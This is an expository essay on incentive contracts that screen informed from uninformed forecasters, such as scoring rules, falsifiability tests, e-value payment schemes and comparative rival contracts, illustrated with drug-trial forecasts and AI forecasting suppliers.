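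The funder must be able to prevent the advisor from withdrawing after it signs. An expert that signs and then finds the odds are even would want to withdraw, and allowing this would bring back the old problem. The funder also needs to know how the outcome probabilities are distributed across its trials. If they were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, even a perfect expert would name the wrong outcome 45% of the time and would refuse a payment of 0.35.

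### An expert that can run a study

The contract that combines a payment with a penalty comes from work on the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule something out. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) turns this idea into a contract that requires the advisor to declare some outcome impossible. The advisor receives a payment u, and suffers a penalty d if that outcome occurs.

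An urn holding balls of n colors illustrates this. An advisor that has seen inside names the rarest color, which is drawn with probability at most 1/n, so it accepts if u is at least d/n. An advisor that has seen nothing can name a color at random and incur the penalty with probability exactly 1/n, whatever the urn contains, so it accepts as well.

The method still fails with a longer record. Suppose the advisor must keep ruling out some future run of results, however many have already come in. It can choose a random string to rule out for the next 10 results, then another for the 11 after that, then another for the next 12, and so on. The chance that any of these strings ever occurs is at most 1 in 512, however the trials turn out, so a penalty 500 times the payment would not deter this advisor.

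Whitmeyer and Zhang keep the contract but let the expert gather more evidence before it names an outcome. For example, the expert might think two accounts of the drug equally likely, one implying a 5/8 chance of success and the other 3/8. A pilot study that showed which account was right would cut the expert's chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8.

Suppose the study costs the expert 0.05 points, the payment is 0.475 and the penalty is 1.

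| Advisor, starting from even odds | Payment | Average penalty | Study cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that runs the study | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expert that skips the study | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Uninformed advisor | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.025 |

The expert gains $500 on average and the uninformed advisor loses $250. The contract also gives the expert a reason to do the work, since the expert would lose money by signing and then guessing.

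Whitmeyer and Zhang's Theorem 1 states that a contract of this form screens, provided that experts can learn. Assumption A formalizes this condition. The argument needs it to ensure that an expert with even or nearly even beliefs can carry out, at a finite cost, a study that would lower its chance of naming the wrong outcome.

Suppose there are two outcomes, and let m be the probability that an advisor gives to the less likely one. Without a study, the contract is worth u − dm to that advisor. Since m cannot exceed 1/2, this value is lowest for an advisor with even beliefs (m = 1/2). If the funder sets u just below d/2, the value there is slightly negative, so an uninformed advisor with even beliefs refuses. But experts whose m is at most u/d accept without studying.

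The remaining experts have m between u/d and 1/2. A study that lowers their chance of a penalty by g is worth dg to them. They accept the contract if dg covers the cost of the study plus their expected loss under the contract without it, which is at most d/2 − u. The funder can increase dg without changing d/2 − u by raising d and raising u by half that amount. In the example, dg is 0.125, which is more than the study's cost of 0.05 plus the maximum expected loss of 0.025.

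An uninformed advisor can no longer earn what an expert with the same belief earns, because the expert's report depends on the result of a study that the uninformed advisor cannot run. The theorem therefore depends on what a probability of 1/2 represents. Screening is possible if the probability reflects missing evidence that an expert could collect, but not if the outcome is like a fair coin toss, because then no study would help and the uninformed advisor could again earn as much as the expert. Trial results involve both kinds of uncertainty. An expert may be able to find out whether a drug works, but luck still affects which patients enroll and how they fare.

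A Brier contract is less suited to this purpose. Moving from 1/2 to 3/8 or 5/8 raises the expected Brier score by only 2 × (1/8)² = 0.031, which is less than the study costs, so the funder would have to nearly double the stakes to make the study worthwhile. The funder would then learn the advisor's probability, whereas under the payment-and-penalty contract it learns only which outcome the advisor thinks less likely.

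### How large the penalty must be

The expert in the pilot-study example needs a payment of at least 3d/8 plus the cost of the study, where d is the penalty. The uninformed advisor refuses only if the payment is below d/2. A payment can meet both conditions only if the penalty is more than eight times the cost of the study. The penalty must therefore be more than $4,000 for a $500 study and more than $1.6 million for a real pilot costing $200,000. An advisor with limited liability may not be able to pay the larger amount, so a cap on the penalty can rule out screening even where experts can learn.

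The funder does not need to know the exact study cost. With a payment of 0.475 and a penalty of 1, an evenly uncertain expert accepts at any study cost up to 0.10.

Some uninformed advisors may be able to learn a little. Suppose one can run a poor study that lowers its chance of a penalty from 1/2 to 7/16. If the study also costs 0.05, the advisor expects to lose 0.0125 by signing and studying, so it refuses. If the study is free, it expects to gain 0.0375, so it accepts. To exclude this advisor, the funder would have to set the payment between 0.425 and 0.4375, which leaves the real expert with almost nothing.

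### Which uninformed advisors still accept

An uninformed advisor accepts the contract whenever m, the smaller of the probabilities it assigns to success and failure, is at most u/d, the payment divided by the penalty. With a payment of 0.475 and a penalty of 1, it refuses only if it believes the chance of success is between 0.475 and 0.525. An advisor that has no evidence but feels 60% sure of success will therefore accept.

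By Whitmeyer and Zhang's weaker definition, this still counts as screening. The contract also deters an advisor that judges by the worst case, since tossing a coin guarantees it only −0.025. Strong screening would require an uninformed advisor to refuse whatever it believes, and no contract achieves that. An expert that is already certain of the outcome must be willing to accept the contract, and an uninformed advisor that is certain of the same outcome for no good reason expects the same payment, so it would accept too.

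Raising the stakes widens the range of beliefs at which the uninformed advisor refuses the contract. With a penalty of 10 and a payment of 3.85, the evenly uncertain expert still gains 0.05 after paying for its study. The uninformed advisor refuses at any belief between 0.385 and 0.615, and would lose 1.15 points if it accepted at even odds. However large the stakes, this range cannot grow beyond 3/8 to 5/8, because outside it the study would no longer change which outcome the expert names. A better study would allow a wider range.

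Advisors that sign because of an unfounded belief lose money on average, but the loss can take many trials to show. If the true odds are even, they lose an average of 0.025 points per trial under the smaller contract, while the result of a single trial typically varies by 0.5. It takes about 400 trials for the expected total loss to match the typical variation from chance. Under the contract for the 1/4-or-3/4 case, where the average loss is 0.15 per trial, it takes about 11.

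### AI systems with search and tools

An AI model that can search, query databases and run code fits Whitmeyer and Zhang's definition of expertise better than it fits the older one. Two suppliers may use the same model, which gives the same probability for a new trial if it answers without looking anything up. If only one supplier has connected the model to a database of early-stage results and the software to analyze them, only that supplier can learn more before answering. The study then costs as much as a search session. If that is $20 and the tools help as much as the pilot study did, a penalty of a little over $160 would make screening possible. Caps on liability are therefore a much smaller obstacle here than for an advisor that has to run a laboratory.

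The funder has to find out how much the tools help. It could run the system on recent trials with and without them and count how often it names the wrong outcome. The tools may not help. In Koyun's tests, a conventional model trained on the trial registry did worse when it had the fields that identified the treatment. The funder also has to check that the result is not already online, or it would be paying an expert's fee for a lookup.

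If the useful evidence is public, an uninformed supplier can buy the same search and become informed. The contract then no longer separates the two suppliers, but the funder still gets a better forecast than it had. Its remaining concern is whether it could have run the search itself for less money.

A supplier may also learn from its customers. In the main result of Silva's paper, an expert with no special ability permanently keeps a reputation for having it. Clients tell the expert what they know, it uses this to advise later clients, and its success attracts more clients. Silva was inspired by the oracle at Delphi, whose priests heard from influential visitors from many lands. An AI supplier used by many drug companies could be in a similar position if its agreements allowed it to use what they reveal. A contract based on results would treat the supplier as an expert, and a funder that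 only wants good forecasts has no reason to object. But the funder would have reason to worry if it planned to rely on the supplier for a kind of drug that none of the other clients worked on.

Overconfidence is the more serious problem. The contract deters a model only when it reports a probability close to 1/2, and an overconfident model will rarely do that when it knows nothing. The funder does better if the company decides whether to sign and has measured how often its system is right. A company that knows its system names the wrong outcome half the time will refuse a payment of 0.475, however high a probability the model reports for a particular drug. The funder must then be able to collect the penalty from the company, for example from a bond posted in advance.

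### Tests that never close

If no probabilities are ruled out and no expert can learn more, only one kind of contract remains for a lone advisor, and it needs an unlimited supply of results. Olszewski and Sandroni give a simple version based on Popper's example of white swans. Applied to drug trials, their contract gives the advisor 0.05 points for submitting a model of the whole endless series of trials. The funder then chooses a number k such that the model gives at most a 1% chance that the series opens with k or more successes in a row and then has a failure. The advisor loses 1 point if the series does open this way. For a model that gives every trial an even chance of success, the smallest such k is 7.

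An informed advisor expects to keep at least 0.04. An uninformed advisor may choose its model at random, but for any lottery it uses, some number N is at least as large as k for 95% of the models it might draw. If the series opened with N successes and then a failure, the advisor would lose at least 0.90 on average, so an uninformed advisor that judges by the worst case refuses the contract.

Suppose, however, that the funder will see only 1,000 trials. An uninformed advisor can submit a model in which every trial succeeds with probability 0.999. For this model k is 4,603, so the advisor can never owe the penalty. The same strategy works for any fixed limit on the number of trials.

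Even with endless data, the uninformed advisor fails only if the series opens with a very long run of successes, which hardly any funder of drug trials will see. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 global category test addresses this weakness. It starts from a list of endless series chosen so that every finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. Around each series on the list, the test marks off a neighborhood of series that agree with it for a long time. It makes these neighborhoods so small that the submitted model gives them almost no probability in total. The test repeats this with ever smaller neighborhoods and rejects the model if the actual results fall inside some neighborhood every time. A correct model passes with probability one. However an uninformed advisor randomizes, it is certain to fail on a topologically large set of series. Topological size describes how the series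 are spread among all the others and implies nothing about how probable they are, so Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an uninformed advisor is likely to fail.

One variant of the test can reject a model after finitely many results, but has no deadline for doing so. An uninformed advisor can provably pass any test in which every acceptance comes after a finite number of results. The funder can therefore never tell the advisor that it has passed and is free of the penalty. Such a contract does little to deter a supplier that expects to be out of business in ten years, or that cares less about costs so far away.

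The order of payments also matters. The swan contract pays the advisor first and may charge it later. In the reverse, which Olszewski and Sandroni call a verification contract, the advisor may pay at the start and can only receive money afterwards. They show that no verification contract screens out an uninformed advisor that judges by the worst case, if payoffs in the distant future are small and an informed advisor accepts the contract whatever the true process is. If becoming informed costs anything, the uninformed advisor would rather submit a model at random than pay to learn.

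## Charging an entry fee and paying by the strength of evidence

Charging advisors a fee to enter does not keep out the uninformed if the contract has to attract every informed advisor. It does work if the funder drops that requirement and instead sets a standard it wants advisors to exceed. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such a contract. The advisor pays a fee to take a test, and its reward depends on how strongly the results suggest that it exceeds the standard. A null advisor is one whose true performance does not meet the standard, and it is bluffing if it enters anyway.

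### A $10 million test

In their example, a company seeking approval for a new drug pays $10 million for a trial, which leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. The company knows whether its drug is effective, but the regulator does not. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million (0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5) and does not run the trial, while one with an effective drug expects to gain $70 million.

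If approval is worth $1 billion, the same trial gives the bluffer an expected profit of $40 million. If 20 ineffective drugs are then tested for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. The regulator could deter the bluffer again with a stricter test that approves only 0.5% of ineffective drugs, which would bring the bluffer's expected profit back to −$5 million.

Whether a 5% error rate is strict enough therefore depends on the size of the prize. Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total.

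| Rule for approval | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Bluffer's expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

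They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out lawsuits, skeptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation, all of which make bluffing less attractive.

For drug companies, the cost of the trial is itself the deterrent. But an AI advisor can answer a set of test questions for only a few dollars, so the funder has to charge a fee.

### When bluffing cannot pay

Let C be the fee, L ≥ 0 the reward, and E = L/C the reward as a multiple of the fee. The advisor's expected profit is C × (the average of E, minus 1), so no null advisor can expect a profit if and only if the average of E is at most 1 for every null advisor.

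*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis, which here is that the advisor is null. Bluffing is therefore unprofitable on average if and only if the reward divided by the fee is an e-value. If the contract offers a choice of reward rules, each must meet this condition.

For a pass-or-fail prize R that a null advisor wins with probability at most α, the condition becomes that αR is at most the fee C. With a fee of $10 million and a prize of $1 billion, the test may pass at most 1% of null advisors. Under any reward rule, the condition also limits a null advisor's chance of earning at least 20 times the fee to 1 in 20, because a higher chance would by itself raise the advisor's average reward above the fee.

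Bates and colleagues prove that these contracts are also the ones that give the principal the best worst-case result. A principal that doesn't know how many advisors are null has to allow for nearly all of them being null. If null advisors can profit, enough of them may enter to leave the principal worse off than if it had offered nothing. If they can't, the worst outcome is that no skilled advisors enter. Offering no contract gives the same guarantee, so the benefit of these contracts comes from the skilled advisors that do enter. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend letting each advisor pick any e-value it likes, because the widest choice attracts the largest number of them.

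### Twenty fresh trials

Suppose the funder draws 20 drug trials whose results are not yet public, and the advisor predicts success or failure for each. About half of such trials succeed, so the funder sets the standard at 50% accuracy. The advisor claims 70%. Its reward starts at one fee and is multiplied by 1.4 for each correct prediction and by 0.6 for each wrong one. With k correct, it receives

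fee × 1.4^k × 0.6^(20−k).

The two factors are likelihood ratios, the probability of a result under the claim divided by its probability under the standard. A correct answer has probability 0.7 under the claim and 0.5 under the standard, so its factor is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The factor for a wrong answer is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

If the advisor's true accuracy is a, each trial multiplies its expected reward by 1.4a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.6 + 0.8a. At 50% accuracy this factor is 1, so the expected reward after 20 trials equals the fee, and below 50% it is less than the fee. At 60% the factor is 1.08, and the expected reward is 1.08²⁰ ≈ 4.7 fees. At 70% the factor is 1.16, and the expected reward is 1.16²⁰ ≈ 19.5 fees.

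| Correct out of 20 | Reward in fees | Chance at 50% accuracy | Chance at 60% | Chance at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 0.95 or less | 86.8% | 58.4% | 22.8% |
| 13 | 2.2 | 7.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| 14 | 5.2 | 3.7% | 12.4% | 19.2% |
| 15 | 12.1 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 17.9% |
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 13.0% |
| 17 or more | 66 to 837 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 10.7% |

An advisor with 60% accuracy loses money more often than not, even though its expected profit is large. A longer test makes this worse. After 200 trials, its expected reward would be nearly five million times the fee, but with a typical score of 120 correct it would receive only 0.6 times the fee. Bates and colleagues note that risk-averse null advisors still decline the contract, but some risk-averse skilled advisors may decline it too.

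The funder has to choose the cases carefully. If 70% of the chosen trials succeeded, an advisor that always predicted success would be right 70% of the time. The standard should therefore be the best accuracy an advisor can reach without knowing anything about the individual drugs.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose all 20 drugs work by the same mechanism and succeed or fail together. An advisor that tosses one coin and gives the same answer 20 times has a 50% chance of being right about all of them, and it earns an average of 418 times the fee.

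### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

An advisor that tosses a coin for each trial is right half the time on average, whatever the results, so it expects to get back exactly its fee. The impossibility theorem implies that it would be sure of an expected profit if every informed advisor had one, but under this contract some informed advisors do not. If each of the 20 drugs has exactly an even chance of success, an advisor that knows this will also be right only half the time on average and expect only to get back its fee. The funder is willing to lose this advisor because it has asked for accurate predictions, not knowledge of the odds.

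The contract also rewards accuracy on fresh cases, which is harder to imitate than a stated probability.

An advisor with exactly 50% accuracy is indifferent between entering and staying out. A funder that wants such advisors to expect to lose money can pay, say, 95% of each reward.

### Claims that exaggerate

So far, the funder has fixed the claimed accuracy at 70%. It might prefer to let the advisor state its own accuracy, both to learn the number and to match the reward to it. For a claimed accuracy c, the likelihood-ratio factors are 2c for a correct answer and 2(1 − c) for a wrong one. Every such contract deters bluffing, but an informed advisor expects to earn more by overstating its accuracy. An advisor with 60% accuracy expects 2.2 fees if it claims 60%, 4.7 if it claims 70%, and 38.3 if it claims 100%. The 100% contract pays over a million fees for a perfect score and nothing otherwise,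 and this advisor would get a perfect score about once in 27,000 attempts.

Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, finds the same problem with normally distributed measurements, where every advisor above the standard prefers to make the largest claim available. He looks for menus that deter null advisors, attract all others and make it best for them to report the true value. He also requires each contract to be admissible, meaning that the principal could not raise any payment without lowering another or making bluffing profitable.

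One test case is not enough to meet all these requirements. With a standard of 50% and a single right-or-wrong answer, every admissible contract pays 1 + λ(x − ½) times the entry fee, where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is between 0 and 2. Every advisor with accuracy above 50% prefers the largest λ on offer, so their choices don't show how far above 50% they are.

Two cases are enough. Let X and Y be the results on two independent cases, scored in the same way, and let m be the claimed accuracy. For a standard of 50%, Ramdas's contract pays

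1 + √2 · η · (X − ½) · (1 + mY)/√(1 + m²)

fees, where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the stakes. The first case decides whether the advisor gains or loses, and the second changes the amount. A higher claim makes the amount depend more on the second answer. For an advisor with true accuracy a, independence turns the average of the product into a product of averages, so its expected profit is proportional to (a − ½)(1 + ma)/√(1 + m²). Above 50%, this is largest when m equals a.

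The funder can split its 20 trials into ten pairs and multiply the ten results, which leaves the honest claim the best one. With η just below 1, an advisor with 60% accuracy can expect the following:

| Claimed accuracy | Likelihood-ratio contract | Ramdas's contract on ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 2.2 fees | 4.60 fees |
| 70% | 4.7 fees | 4.59 fees |
| 100% | 38.3 fees | 4.41 fees |

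An advisor with 70% accuracy that claims 70% expects a reward of 19.4 fees, almost as much as under the original contract. So honesty costs the funder little, but the incentive for it is weak. Claiming 70% instead of 60% lowers the expected reward by less than half a percent, and an advisor that wants to impress other customers might accept that loss.

Ramdas assumes that the advisor makes its claim before a verifiable test and cares only about its average payment. He also proves that the score needs a lower limit. If the funder measured average profit from following the advice, and a single loss could be arbitrarily large, any contract that deterred all null advisors would also leave every skilled advisor with no expected gain. This is because an advisor that looks excellent in any finite test can still have a tiny chance of a loss that outweighs all its gains. Scoring each prediction as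 right or wrong avoids this problem.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Trial results arrive over months or years, and an advisor may try to stop when its record looks good. If the funder pays as soon as the advisor's accuracy is significantly above 50% by a standard 5% test, an advisor that guesses by tossing a coin will eventually have a lucky enough run to get paid.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) identifies the contracts that are safe against this. If the funder pays once, at the end, bluffing is unprofitable under every stopping rule if and only if the running reward divided by the fee is an e-process. An e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value under the null is at most one whenever the advisor stops, as long as the advisor cannot see ahead. The running product of 1.4s and 0.6s qualifies,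 because a null advisor cannot expect the next prediction to raise it.

A supplier may not want to wait until the end for its money, but the funder cannot pay out the highest value that the product has reached. Chugg and colleagues instead suggest milestones, where the funder pays r the first time the product reaches a level a. A null advisor has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching that level, so the funder pays it at most r/a on average. Bluffing doesn't pay if the values of r/a for all the milestones add up to no more than the fee. For example, the funder could pay 0.2 times the fee when the product first reaches 2, another 0.4 times the fee at 4 and another 6.4 times the fee at 8. The average payments to a null advisor are then at most 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 times the fee, which add up to the fee.

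In their simulations, the advisor is 70% accurate, the standard is 50%, and the advisor chooses how much to stake on each prediction. If the advisor values money 0.5% less for each prediction it has to wait, stakes equivalent to the 1.4 and 0.6 factors earn at least 98% of the best possible amount. If it values money 10% less, the same stakes earn only 63% under the milestones above, so an impatient advisor would want different stakes.

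The funder may also be the one who stops. Velasevic and colleagues show that paying a fixed amount per success can fail if the client leaves after the first one. The provider then gets one payment however long it takes, so it may earn more by using a much cheaper model that fails more often. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes fails if the client leaves after the first failure, because the provider is then never paid. Their solution, which addresses hidden effort, also bases payment on a running likelihood ratio.

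A short test is also easier to pass by luck. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets the company choose how many patients to enroll, at a cost for each, and shows that a company whose product is below the standard prefers the smallest trial allowed. An advisor with 45% accuracy has a 1.8% chance of getting 5 out of 5 and a 0.6% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20, and both scores pass a 5% significance test. Under a pass mark of this kind, the funder should fix the number of cases itself.

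### Advisors that are unsure of their own quality

Bates and colleagues assume that the advisor knows whether it is null, which they name as a major limitation. In the drug example with a $100 million prize, suppose a company believes its drug is ineffective with probability q. Its expected profit is 100 × (0.05q + 0.80(1 − q)) − 10 = 70 − 75q million dollars, so it enters whenever q is below 93%. The contract deters companies that know their drug is useless but admits many that strongly suspect it. If every company had a q of 90%, all would enter, and 36% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

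A company's decision to enter therefore reveals something about its doubts, but not much when the prize is large. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that dislike risk, which would need to be more confident before paying the fee.

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, show how a principal can learn q from the advisor's choice among several contracts. Each contract combines a pass mark, a fee and a prize. Suppose an advisor has either 50% or 70% accuracy and is unsure which. The funder offers two tests of 20 trials each:

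- a strict test with a fee of $1,000, which pays $15,000 for 14 or more correct;
- a lenient test with a fee of $7,000, which pays $20,000 for 12 or more correct.

An advisor with 50% accuracy loses money on average under both tests. One that puts its chance of being null below 59% expects to earn more from the lenient test, and one that puts it between 59% and 98% expects to earn more from the strict test. The confident advisor pays more for an easier test, which suits the funder because a good advisor is then less likely to fail by bad luck. With a full range of contracts, each advisor's best choice reveals its exact q, so the principal makes the same trade-off between false approvals and missed discoveries as if it had already known q. This uses the mathematics of proper scoring rules, and Shi and colleagues show that the principal can make its extra cost as small as it likes.

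The fee can also keep out good advisors that are unsure of their own competence. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that refunds part of a developer's trial costs if the product is approved. Neither party knows how good the product is. After each batch of patients, both update their beliefs, and the developer decides whether to continue. The regulator approves the product once the accumulated e-value passes a fixed threshold, which limits the probability of approving a substandard product to a chosen level, however long the trial runs. In simulations with data on antibiotics, the scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with ordinary one-stage trials. Such a refund need not encourage bluffing. In the $100 million example, refunding the whole $10 million on approval would reduce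 the bluffer's expected loss only from $5 million to $4.5 million.

Menus and refunds help only if the advisor's doubts are realistic, and AI models are often overconfident. An advisor that is right 50% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 70% expects the 20-trial test to pay 19.5 times the fee, so it will enter. On average it gets the fee back, so its losses may not correct that estimate either. Only the test then protects the funder, and about six in 1,000 such advisors would get 16 or more trials right. A funder that gives successful advisors a say in its decisions should set a separate passing score for that role, based on how much harm a lucky advisor could do.

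### Leaked cases and selective entry

All these calculations assume that a null advisor has no more than an even chance on each case. If the result of even one case leaks to it, its expected reward rises from 1 fee to 1.4 fees, which makes bluffing profitable. With five leaked results the expected reward is 5.4 fees, and with all 20 it is 837.

If the funder suspects that up to two of the 20 results have leaked, it can raise the standard to 55%. The factors become 0.70/0.55 = 1.27 and 0.30/0.45 = 0.67, and an advisor that has seen two results and guesses the rest would be paid 0.93 times its fee on average. The higher standard also cuts the average payment to an honest advisor with 70% accuracy from 19.5 times the fee to 5.7 times.

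Reusing cases makes leaks more likely. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018), a paper on selling AI models, warns that a seller can learn about a test by comparing the scores of different products. The seller also has reason to distrust the buyer, who might design a test that gives the model a low score to lower the price. The paper proposes secure computation, cryptographic methods that let two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. For forecasts, a simpler precaution is to have a third party draw the cases at random from trials that have not yet reported.

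Selective entry does as much damage as a leak. Suppose a coin-tossing advisor can see its score before deciding whether to pay the fee. It enters only with 13 or more correct, which happens 13% of the time, and then makes an average profit of 4.9 fees without any risk. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026) show in *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* that if advisors can see their results first, bluffing is profitable under any contract that might ever give a null advisor more than its fee.

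The principal can still get a weaker guarantee, a limit on the average share of its rewards that goes to null advisors, if it counts everyone who stays out as having produced no evidence. It then needs to know in advance everyone who might enter, and if most of them stay out, it must require very strong evidence before paying anyone. A funder that commissions its own test can avoid the problem by collecting the fee before it draws the cases.

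Even a clean test result applies only to the system tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the terms of six AI providers and found no contractual guarantee that a particular model would stay the same. Four of the six documented general model names that they redirect to newer models over time. Four offered fixed versions, but OpenAI stated that changes to its infrastructure can alter the output of the same model a few times a year. The funder should therefore test a fixed version, require the supplier to use it, and repeat the test periodically with new cases.

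### Rewards too large to pay

With a fee of $10,000, the 20-trial contract promises $8.4 million for a perfect score. The funder may not have that much, and an advisor that doubts it will be paid has less reason to enter. This matters because an advisor with 70% accuracy gets about 62% of its expected reward from the large payments for scoring 17 or more, which it does 11% of the time.

Capping the reward never makes bluffing profitable, because it only lowers payments, but it leaves unused some of what the funder could safely offer. Bates and colleagues prove that under a cap, a skilled advisor facing a single null alternative does best with an all-or-nothing prize, set as high as the cap allows. With a cap of 20 fees, the last contract also pays a smaller prize of 15.8 fees for exactly 14 correct, because scores are whole numbers.

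| True accuracy | No cap | Original rewards, cut off at 20 fees | 20 fees for 15 or more correct, 15.8 for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 19.5 | 8.4 | 11.4 |

Several advisors may also have to share a fixed budget. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas scale all the rewards down proportionally when the total exceeds the budget, which again keeps bluffing unprofitable. However, a good advisor may then receive almost nothing if a rival's evidence grows faster than its own. Capping the evidence counted for each advisor prevents this.

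A lower fee lets the funder afford every payment, but it makes gains outside the contract harder to offset. Suppose the fee is $10,000, the prize is $200,000, and passing the test would also bring the supplier $1 million in business from other customers. A bluffer who passes would gain $1.2 million, so the test may pass at most 0.83% of null advisors. The funder therefore has to require 16 correct answers out of 20, which an advisor with 70% accuracy achieves only 24% of the time.

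## Paying rival advisors by comparison

A funder with only a single trial, and so no batch of test cases, can ask two advisors the same question and pay each according to how its forecast compares with the other's. An uninformed advisor then risks being compared with a rival that knows the truth. Barreras and Riascos designed a contract based on this risk. It needs only one result, and the funder doesn't have to know whether either advisor is informed.

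### Paying the difference in scores

Each advisor receives its own Brier score, minus its rival's score, plus a small bonus ε. Neither sees the other's forecast before submitting its own. If the true chance of success is t, and the two advisors report p and q, the first one expects

2(t − q)² − 2(t − p)² + ε.

Suppose the true chance is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.02 points, or $200 at $10,000 a point.

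| First advisor reports | Second advisor reports | First expects | Second expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | $2,000 | −$1,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | $200 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $200 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | $3,400 | −$3,000 |

The two scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the funder always pays $400 in total, and any other money passes from one advisor to the other. The last row shows that the contract rewards even an uninformed advisor for being less wrong than its rival. Two informed advisors earn only the bonus. An advisor that expected its rival to know the true chance would not pay more than $200 to learn it.

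An informed advisor always accepts. Reporting p = t makes the second term zero and leaves the advisor with 2(t − q)² + ε, which is at least ε whatever the rival reports. Any other report would earn the advisor less, so it reports honestly.

Now take an uninformed advisor that judges by the worst case and thinks the chance could be anywhere from a to b. For any report it makes, the worst rival is one that reports the truth, because then the first term is zero and the advisor expects ε − 2(t − p)². Randomizing, which protected the uninformed advisor under a single-advisor contract, makes matters worse here. If the advisor draws its report from a lottery with mean m, its average squared error is (t − m)² plus the variance of the lottery, so it would do better to report m every time. But m is at least (b − a)/2 away from either a or b. The most the advisor can guarantee itself is therefore

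ε − (b − a)²/2,

and it refuses if ε is less than (b − a)²/2.

### The size of the bonus

Barreras and Riascos set the bonus ε higher than this, at half the squared distance (the sum of squared differences over all outcomes) between two forecasts that the uninformed advisor finds plausible. The correct limit is a quarter of the squared distance.

Suppose the advisor thinks the chance lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The squared distance between those two forecasts is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5, so the published rule gives a bonus of 0.25. If the advisor reports 1/2, its expected loss to a rival that knows the truth is at most 2 × (1/4)² = 0.125. Its expected profit is therefore at least 0.125, or $1,250, so it accepts.

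The error is in the last line of the proof, which averages the squared distances from some forecast to the two plausible ones and takes that average to be at least half the squared distance between the two. At their midpoint, the average is only a quarter of that squared distance. The theorem still holds if ε is below a quarter of the squared distance, which is 0.125 in the example. This limit is low enough for any number of outcomes, and it can't be raised when there are only two outcomes and the two forecasts are at the ends of the advisor's range.

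Barreras and Riascos suggest that the funder could ask the advisor for the two plausible forecasts. An advisor that understood why it was being asked would name 0 and 1, which would raise the limit on the bonus to 0.5. The funder is safer choosing a small bonus itself. With a bonus of 0.02, the contract deters every worst-case advisor whose range of plausible chances is wider than 0.2.

### Why a rival changes the result

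Under any single-advisor contract, an advisor that thinks 1/4 and 3/4 equally likely expects the same payment as one that knows the chance is 1/2. The impossibility theorem relies on this equivalence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, explain that the equivalence disappears when a rival knows the true chance. With a bonus of 0.02, an advisor that reports 1/2 against such a rival gains 0.02 if the chance is 1/2 but loses 0.105 on average if it is 1/4 or 3/4.

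An uninformed advisor can be deterred even if it doesn't judge by the worst case. Suppose it thinks 1/4 and 3/4 are equally likely to be right, and believes that its rival either knows which is right or reports 1/2. If it thinks the rival knows with probability r, its expected payoff is 0.02 − 0.125r, so it refuses the contract when r is above 16%. The funder therefore needs a plausibly informed rival and gains by making the rival's qualifications known.

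The contract doesn't deter an overconfident advisor. If it is certain that the chance is 0.8, it expects to earn at least the bonus against any rival, because it believes any rival that disagrees is mistaken. Barreras and Riascos propose that when only one advisor accepts, the funder can treat it as informed and offer it a separate contract for honest reporting. That inference is unsafe with AI models, because the one that accepts may just be more overconfident.

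The contract can also separate two advisors that each know something. Suppose one knows the chance to within 0.1 and the other only to within 0.2. If each reports the middle of its range, the first can expect to lose at most 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to a perfectly informed rival, and the second at most 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. With a bonus of 0.05, the first can guarantee itself an expected gain of at least 0.03 and accepts, while the second faces a possible expected loss of 0.03 and refuses. The published contract gives the bonus as γ², but the proof uses γ. A funder using the printed formula with γ = 0.05 would offer 0.0025 and attract neither advisor. The funder must also know roughly how precise each advisor's knowledge is, which it may not.

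### Comparing long records

Other researchers have studied whether a funder with many results can tell which of two rival advisors is informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one of them is. For each advisor, their test multiplies the probabilities the advisor gave to the outcomes that occurred, and it picks the advisor with the larger product.

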